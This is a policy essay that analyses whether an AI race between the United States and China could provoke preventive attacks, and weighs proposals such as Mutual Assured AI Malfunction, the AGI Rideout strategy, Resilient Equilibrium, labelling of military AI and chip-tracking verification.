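*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) considers both whether an AI lead would be decisive and whether it would provoke attack. Its framework has four variables, quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic: the shift in power that leaders expect, how well each way of stopping it would work, what a state would lose by using each one, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Conflict here includes excessive demands that the rival might make once it is stronger, so the framework covers the fear of worse peace terms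 that is central to the bargaining model.

Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A retitled version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions about preventive attacks instead of preventive wars.

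The second finding may seem odd, since a state has more to lose from a rival's monopoly than from the end of its own. A likely reason is that the state with the monopoly has less to guess about. It knows that AGI is possible and what it can do, and it could use AGI in the attack. The table gives an example with invented numbers:

| | To prevent a rival's monopoly | To preserve its own monopoly |
|---|---|---|
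| Chance that the rival succeeds if left alone | 30% | 90% |
| Chance that this would shift power decisively | 30% | 80% |
| Chance that an attack would stop it | 50% | 70% |
| Loss that the attack would avert | 100 | 40 |
| Expected benefit of attacking | 4.5 | 20 |

Only the state with the monopoly attacks if an attack does 10 units of harm to the attacker, and neither state attacks if the harm is 50 units, which is still little for a war between nuclear powers.

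If Burdette and Demelash are right and the United States reached AGI first, the more likely attack would be an American one on a Chinese project that was about to catch up. Many accounts instead have China attacking an American project before it succeeds. The closest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, which ended without an attack. But the United States had few bombs then and could not have stopped the Soviet army with them, whereas a country with AGI might expect to win more easily.

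The low estimate depends on leaders believing they would have time to catch up. Clark reports that Burdette and Demelash expect less danger if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, and more if self-improving AI could change the military balance very quickly. In the worst case, leaders believe that a rival's AGI would put them permanently at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them, and that force could prevent this without starting a general war, which is hard to believe if the rival is a nuclear power.

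China may not want to attack. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, copy the result, and rely on being better at putting it to use. In that case, sabotage would backfire by delaying the research that China hoped to steal. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the American government could control AGI built by a private company.

Attacking would also be difficult. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf are consistent with this argument, because they disrupted cloud services in one region, which is much easier than ending a great power's AI programme. Mazarr also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be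 good enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack.

Hidden sabotage may be attractive even when war is not. Mueller notes that even a tiny chance of success may make an attack attractive if the attacker gives up very little by trying. Giving up 1 unit of value for a 5 per cent chance of gaining 30 through hacking is worthwhile, unless the victim is likely to trace the attack and retaliate. The reasons for thinking war unlikely are therefore little guide to how often rivals would try to corrupt each other's training runs.

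*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, divides the case for MAIM, in which a threat of attack prevents a bid for superintelligence, into three claims: China expects that an American monopoly on superintelligence would leave it almost powerless, China is willing to attack to avoid that, and the United States would back down when threatened. If each claim has an even chance of being true given the ones before it, there is a 75 per cent chance that China would not be willing to attack, a 12.5 per cent chance that the United States would back down, and a 12.5 per cent chance that China would attack. Anything that makes China's threat more serious therefore also makes war more likely, unless it makes the United States more willing to back down.

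### Beliefs that matter more than facts

Leaders will act on what they think AI can do. Chinese leaders may still attack if Fearon is right about submarines but they do not believe it. They may also be complacent when Fearon is wrong, and let a rival disarm them without a fight. This is why Mueller considers beliefs, including beliefs about what would follow from being second, more important than the true rate of progress.

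Clark concludes from Burdette and Demelash's work that leaders who grasp how powerful AI could become are more likely to consider force. Advisers who explain AI's potential to leaders might therefore increase the danger of war. But Rendall and colleagues think that politicians who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, though less likely to start a preventive war over it, are also more likely to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI.

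American leaders have sent mixed signals about whether they believe an AI lead would be decisive. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Yet Trump allowed Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China. A Chinese analyst could cite the statements as evidence that the Americans seek dominance, or the chip sales as evidence that they do not take the idea seriously.

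### Whether faster progress is safer

Kreps and Brundage draw opposite conclusions about the speed of AI progress. Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got. Similar uncertainty contributed to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. Faster progress would shorten this period, provided governments could track that progress through published tests and measures of computing power.

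Kreps also expects AGI to help once it exists. It could forecast how a blockade would affect an enemy's politics, or warn a president that Chinese leaders would see a defensive move as preparation for war. If rivals used similar simulations, they might at least agree on which actions were dangerous. But Kreps accepts that such systems could reinforce the same mistaken assumption in several governments.

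Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. Militaries that compete to automate could start what Brundage calls a flash war, in which automated systems react to each other before people understand what is happening. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes. Existing hotlines between governments could be too slow to stop such a war. Rapid progress would also give leaders less time to check whether a reported breakthrough was real.

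Kreps is right only if faster progress shortens the period of uncertainty without raising the yearly risk of war too much. If that risk is 2 per cent, 20 years of uncertainty bring a total risk of about 33 per cent. Four years at 10 per cent bring a total of about 34 per cent, so cutting the period to four years is safer only if the yearly risk stays below about 10 per cent, five times the original level.

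Bargaining theory suggests that it could make each year much more dangerous, because a sudden shift in power leaves less room for a deal than a gradual one. Kreps's argument also requires both speed and openness, and competition tends to force a trade-off between them. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment to avoid helping competitors, which left outsiders with much the same uncertainty that Kreps fears.

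Kreps and Brundage also disagreed about timing. In 2025 Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. The rapid growth in AI's share of AI research in 2026 fits Brundage's timetable better. If that growth continues, governments will get the fast transition that Kreps recommends, but perhaps without the openness.

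### Why leaders might still risk nuclear war

Rendall and colleagues give reasons not to rule out war, though they do not predict it. They think a government would be especially likely to accept the risk if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself at an explosive rate. Leaders could then no longer dismiss superintelligence as speculation, and might think they had only weeks to act. METR found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, which is far short of such an explosion.

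The Cuban missile crisis is their example of a government that risked nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining an advantage. But Kennedy chose a naval blockade over the air strikes that some advisers wanted, and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The crisis shows only that leaders may accept a serious risk of nuclear war to stop a shift in power, and it suggests that they will look for a way to apply pressure without attacking first, as the auction model would predict. The United States can already apply such pressure through export controls on chips.

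An AI race might also lead to war indirectly. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to increase tension between China and the United States, and so to raise the chance that a crisis over the island leads to war. Greater suspicion and less willingness to compromise over this existing dispute would be enough, even if neither government thought a rival laboratory was worth a war.

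### A plan to consider bombing data centres

In August 2026, a proposal from Washington made the question of preventive attack less abstract. In *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026), Jacob Stokes considers how the United States and China would behave if AGI were close or already existed. Stokes argues that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because the country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power and might find this too expensive or unworkable. Stokes also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Chinese policy, though China's AI community, unlike Silicon Valley, does not treat it as its guiding aim.

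The executive summary warns that the race could increase the risk of military conflict in several ways. It recommends an exercise on whether and how to block a Chinese AGI project, and preparations to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. It does not mention bombing, but press accounts reported that Stokes wanted the government to consider military strikes on the data centres behind a Chinese AGI system, possibly before the system was finished, if a surprise breakthrough put China ahead. They also quoted Stokes as saying such an attack would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries.

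OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the idea was widely criticized as reckless. The entry is weak evidence of how many people objected, and its headline makes the proposal sound more definite than the press accounts do. Stokes seems to have wanted officials to think through an extreme option before a crisis forced them to, which is a reasonable purpose for an exercise.

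The argument for a strike is hard to reconcile with the rest of the CNAS report. If AGI does not automatically bring dominance, the United States would have time to respond to a Chinese breakthrough by copying it or strengthening its own forces. A strike would make sense only if officials were confident that the Chinese system would soon be decisive. CNAS also warns that AGI might not arrive at one observable moment, so officials might never have that confidence.

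Publishing the idea could also affect what Chinese leaders believe. A cautious government might start moving its best systems to hidden or hardened sites, even though it has no reason to treat a think tank's report as American policy. American officials would then know less about China's progress. In Debs and Monteiro's model, knowing less makes an attack based only on suspicion more likely.

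## Proposals to keep rivals from attacking

Bargaining and deterrence theory suggest two main reasons why near-peers might attack each other. A rival may gain a lot by striking first, or it may expect the balance of power to shift against it soon. A good proposal should therefore either reduce the gain from striking first or slow or soften the expected shift in power. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the best-known proposal, tries to limit the shift in power by threatening an attack.

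### How MAIM is supposed to work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. That September, Hendrycks and Khoja restated the argument and replied to its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

The argument is that rivals would fear a government that alone had superintelligence, because it could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond and might escape nuclear retaliation. An American promise to use such power peacefully would not reassure Russia. If the Americans lost control of their AI, Russia would be in danger too. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop a superintelligence project whether they expect it to succeed or go wrong.

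Rivals would most want to prevent an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation builds the next. A lead of a few months could then grow into a gap that nobody else could close.

Hendrycks and Khoja also think rivals could stop such a project. The biggest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat for developers to put them underground easily. Most AI companies have lax security. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years.

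A government worried about a rival's project would start with spying and hidden sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. It could then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the other side a chance to back down. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by proponents of MAIM, says that states may give up on seizing AI supremacy if they expect sabotage.

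Several measures are supposed to keep this from escalating. Governments would discuss which projects they would not tolerate, avoid fortifying their own data centres, and eventually let others inspect those data centres and verify where their chips are. Oscar Delaney's article for IAPS lists further steps that a supporter of MAIM might favour. One is to build data centres far from cities and military sites, so that sabotage would kill fewer people. Another is to forgo the strongest cybersecurity, because a rival that can hack a data centre has less need to bomb it.

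### Acting before instead of after

The name imitates mutual assured destruction, but the two arrangements work differently:

| | Mutual vulnerability | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | To destroy the attacker's cities | To wreck the rival's AI project |
| When it acts | After an attack | Before the rival succeeds |
| What it has to know | That an attack happened, and who did it | How close the rival is to dominance |
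| What it has to protect | Its retaliatory forces | Its ability to sabotage |

A government with secure nuclear forces can wait when a warning looks doubtful, because it can still retaliate if the warning is true. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a government that waits too long may lose its only chance to act, so it has more reason to act on weak evidence.

Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption, although most of it is prevention. They compare it to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison now looks poor, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and a much larger war began five months after they wrote.

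### Can anyone see the line?

*Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The first three are that nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing a red line, that the other side can monitor the line, and that it can explain clearly where the line is. Abecassis thinks each of them is hard for MAIM to meet.

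A recursion is a very late place to draw the line, because little may separate it from a decisive weapon. Suppose a recursion would bring dominance in 12 months, and a rival needs four months to detect it and three to escalate from hidden sabotage to open attack. The rival has five months to spare. If the recursion would bring dominance in only six months, the rival must skip steps or begin sabotage before it is sure a recursion is under way.

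Drawing the line earlier is also difficult. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, so governments cannot easily allow progress in the first and forbid it in the second. Developers cannot predict exactly what their next model will do, and they often improve a model considerably after its main training. They can also approach full automation so gradually that no single step seems to justify an attack.

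Jason Ross Arnold similarly argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. They hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections, but Abecassis points out that this is circular, since a government needs to know what a rival is doing before it can make the threat.

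Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that red lines need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure might bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. A state can also use early sabotage to show a rival that it has gone too far.

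A vague threat can deter. But everyone can recognise a national blackout after it happens, whereas recursive self-improvement in AI may look much like ordinary research. Anthropic estimated that Claude already led about a quarter of the company's AI research in August 2026. If Chinese leaders had made automated research their red line, it would be unclear whether they would object at 50 per cent, at 90, or only at 100. Even METR, with access to internal data, could not determine precisely how much the company had sped up, and spies would probably do worse.

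The circularity is less serious, because governments already spy on each other's AI projects and can start from what they learn. Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without MAIM, but a government that has promised to sabotage dangerous projects is under more pressure to act on a bad report than one that has made no such promise.

### Would sabotage be enough?

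In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that attacks would stop a determined country, because it could rebuild its data centres, move training elsewhere or spread the work over many sites. Abecassis adds that developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can usually go back to one from before the sabotage. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other in secret, and both continue more slowly.

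RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected that even effective sabotage might not deter a state from pursuing an AI project. The state loses the project whether it gives it up or a rival wrecks it, so it might as well try.

Suppose ordinary AI is worth 50 to a state, and a bid for dominance is worth 200 if it succeeds and 20 if a rival stops it. If restraint meant giving up so much AI that the state was also left with 20, it would lose nothing by trying. But Hendrycks and Khoja would reserve the threat of severe sabotage for especially dangerous methods, such as recursive self-improvement. This answers the RAND objection, because a state that held back could keep the 50 and would bid for dominance only if it thought its chance of success was greater than one in six.

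The threat of sabotage does not resolve the problem Abecassis raises about the size of the prize. If dominance were worth 1,000 instead of 200, a bid for it would be worthwhile even at a 3.1 per cent chance of success, so sabotage would have to work about 97 per cent of the time to deter it. The argument for MAIM is that rivals will risk carrying out sabotage because the stakes are so high, but the same stakes make the developer more willing to risk being sabotaged.

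Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM would be useful even against a country determined to race. The country would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to buy time, though it implies that deterrence may fail. Delaney mentions that a rival could also cause delay by corrupting a model, or merely claiming to have corrupted it, which would make the owner afraid to use it for military purposes.

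### Is the threat credible, and is it safe?

Mazarr and his colleagues doubted that either country could hit enough targets without nuclear weapons. Even if one could, the victim could deter the sabotage, as Wildeford and Delaney point out. In 2018 the United States declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders might prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war.

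Hendrycks and Khoja respond that critics wrongly judge MAIM as a system of retaliation. They argue that MAIM does not depend on identifying the saboteur, because sabotage can succeed either way. They also expect attitudes to change once governments understand the stakes, noting that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

The first reply works for sabotage that only destroys something. It works poorly for the early, mild sabotage meant as a warning, because the developer can't tell from an anonymous warning whose line it has crossed. The second reply is possible but speculative, and attitudes might not change before the first crisis.

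Mazarr returned to the dispute in 2026 with *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace held because neither side could gain from a first strike. The RAND researchers had warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other with near paranoia. They also noted that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck might be able to block the attack.

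A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, observed that sabotaging a rival's project would not generally stop the rival from sabotaging yours. If so, neither side gains much by going first. But if advanced AI can protect its owner from sabotage, each side must sabotage the other before the other has such AI. MAIM would then be fairly stable while AI was weak, but less stable as superintelligence approached.

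MAIM is better at slowing the shift in power, provided the threatened state gives in. Delaney estimated about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment, a 60 per cent chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Together these estimates give MAIM about a 25 per cent chance of working, but they also imply a 17 per cent chance that China would act and the United States would not back down. Whether that risk is worth taking depends partly on how likely people are to lose control of AI if nobody slows down.

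### Protect, threaten or reassure

Mueller sorts the ways of preventing an attack on an AI project into three approaches in the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

A country can protect its AI project by hiding it, hardening it, defending it or building backups. This directly reduces what an attacker can gain, but the country pays for it even if no attack comes, and the attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. Mueller also counts attacking the rival's means of attack as a form of protection, but such an attack could start the war it was meant to prevent.

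Threatening retaliation may be cheaper, since the United States and China already have powerful armed forces. But threatening to wreck the attacker's AI in return may not be enough. A state that is losing the race might accept the loss of its own AI to destroy a rival's more advanced one, trading "its rook for an opponent's queen", as Mueller and two colleagues put it. Threats of larger retaliation are harder to believe if the attack is small, and useless if nobody can trace the attack. Mueller notes that a government could make escalation look more likely by placing valuable sites near civilians, whereas MAIM is better suited to remote data centres.

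Wildeford and Delaney describe a tougher version in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardens its data centres and hides its progress. These measures would make an attack less attractive, but rivals would fear the shift in power as much as before. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders thought the alternative was worse, and Mueller thinks Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in AI might make the same judgment.

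To reassure a rival that might attack out of fear, the United States could share technology, be more open about its AI projects, or even deliberately leave those projects vulnerable. Such offers work best when the benefits last only as long as both sides keep their commitments. But promises can be broken, and a government will struggle to convince rivals that it is harmless while it races hard to develop advanced AI.

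The approaches also conflict, since a country cannot make its data centres both safe from attack and vulnerable enough to reassure its rivals. Mueller therefore favours measures that help one approach without hurting another. For example, spare capacity gives a country little extra power to attack, and better ways to trace sabotage seem useful under any approach. He also wants the leading country to stop exaggerating what AGI will do for its armed forces, though the American government has limited control over this because companies exaggerate to attract investors.

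### Making it tolerable to lose

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) address the danger that governments will expect the first country with AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter any new military capabilities AI gives its adversaries. It is not a plan to win the race to AGI or slow it down. Frelinger and Mueller draw on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War.

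The first half of the strategy reduces the gain from attacking. The second half reduces the shift in power, which could have a large effect. In the earlier example of a race with one winner, a state attacked once its chance of winning fell below a third, even when offered the whole prize for the current year. If countermeasures let that state keep a quarter of the prize after losing the race, and it still got everything by winning, it would attack only if its chance fell below a ninth. If it could keep more than a third after losing, it would not attack even when certain to lose the race.

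The loser would not have to trust anyone, because its own defences would secure its share. This avoids the commitment problem that makes promises about superintelligence hard to believe.

However, American countermeasures would mainly reassure Americans. China would need its own countermeasures before it felt safe enough to let the United States win, and American planners might not welcome those. Rideout is also hardest to carry out in the case that matters most, a very sudden breakthrough, because there would be no time to build countermeasures.

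### Restraint and resilience

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that such a breakthrough will come. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others. Like Fearon, he expects turning discoveries into products to take time. He thinks the more likely dangers are a series of separate emergencies, such as terrorists using AI to make a pathogen, and that bombing a Chinese data centre would do nothing to solve them.

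Under his alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather better intelligence on AI progress everywhere, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its whole society for AI-related disasters. This preparation is the centre of the plan and includes dispersing and defending AI infrastructure so that nobody could expect to get away with attacking it.

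If power shifts as slowly as Mazarr expects, much of the danger disappears even without the strategy. In the earlier bargaining example, a state attacked when its chance of winning fell from 70 to 50 per cent in one year, but could make a deal when the same fall took ten years. If he is wrong, a government that expects to be dominated will break its promises. The plan's resilience measures would still reduce the gain from an attack, which makes them its strongest part. They overlap heavily with Rideout.

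Staying level with its rival reassures a country that it won't be left behind, but if both countries try to stay level, both keep racing.

### A cartel to mark out military AI

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think arms control for AI itself will fail. They place AI in a "dead zone", where civilian and military uses look alike and are spread throughout the economy. Inspectors could check a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft, but to check an AI model, they might have to see the algorithms, data and plans that a rival would most like to steal.

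Governments could instead make military uses of AI easy to recognise. They might require weapons to run on distinct hardware or isolated networks, or to carry a technical mark that civilian systems lack. Long-range missiles and space rockets similarly became easier to tell apart. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed both in the same way, but by the 1970s they had put the missiles in remote underground silos and kept the space rockets above ground.

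Vaynman and Volpe propose that a cartel of the leading states and companies set the rules. No single country controls enough of the AI industry to impose them, and an agreement between two countries would leave out too many others. Companies might join because governments would pay more for approved systems, help with the cost of compliance, and keep outsiders out of valuable markets.

The cartel would mostly reduce suspicion. In the earlier bargaining example, a leader attacked if it put the chance of a hidden programme above about 22 per cent, so a labelling system that cut its estimate from 25 to 10 per cent would prevent an attack. But labels on weapons would not reveal a recursion in a commercial data centre, which is the danger MAIM is meant to address. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that neither side will get far ahead and that breakthroughs will be fairly public. Their proposal therefore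 suits a long rivalry over AI in ordinary weapons much better than a race for superintelligence.

### Slowing down under inspection

An agreement to slow down AI development most directly addresses the shift in power. If neither country can pull ahead quickly, neither has to strike first. Root's last game suggests that common dangers could make such cooperation attractive, but each side would need to know that the other was complying.

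Brundage thinks inspectors could monitor the most advanced AI systems, though not all the smaller ones. Each chip can do a limited number of calculations per second, and few companies make the best chips, so inspectors could track where the chips are and how they are being used. The aim would be to reduce the amount of computing power that nobody can account for.

The share of chips that inspectors can safely leave unaccounted for depends on how many chips each country has. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips for 100 days, and the United States has a million chips and China 200,000. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of the chips in each country, 50,000 American chips and 10,000 Chinese ones could be working in secret. The United States could finish a hidden run in 200 days, while China would need 1,000. Inspectors would have to account for 99 per cent of the American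 chips to give both countries the same warning time. If better algorithms halved the computing needed, these times would also halve. So even if the two countries' models were equally good, an agreement with the same rules for both could favour the one with more chips.

Counting chips exposes fewer secrets than inspecting models, which partly answers Vaynman and Volpe's concern about what inspections reveal. Abecassis would go further and draw the red lines at making advanced chips and gathering them in large data centres, because outsiders can monitor both. This would also delay the benefits of advanced AI for everyone.

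An agreement would do little to protect a project from a first strike, and records of chip locations could help an attacker. It would also need enforcement, for which Brundage suggests withholding new chips from violators, remotely switching off their existing ones, and imposing tariffs or embargoes, with force as a last resort. He distinguishes such force from a preventive strike because the target would have broken a rule that everyone knew. A nuclear-armed target might not care about the distinction, and the objections to MAIM's credibility would apply here too.

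Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage could lead to such agreements, since governments are unlikely to accept inspections without a strong reason. Delaney thinks MAIM could last only with good verification, because otherwise each side would be tempted to break out first. Brundage notes that past arms control agreements took years of negotiation and technical research. Governments that began this work only after a recursion had started would probably finish too late.
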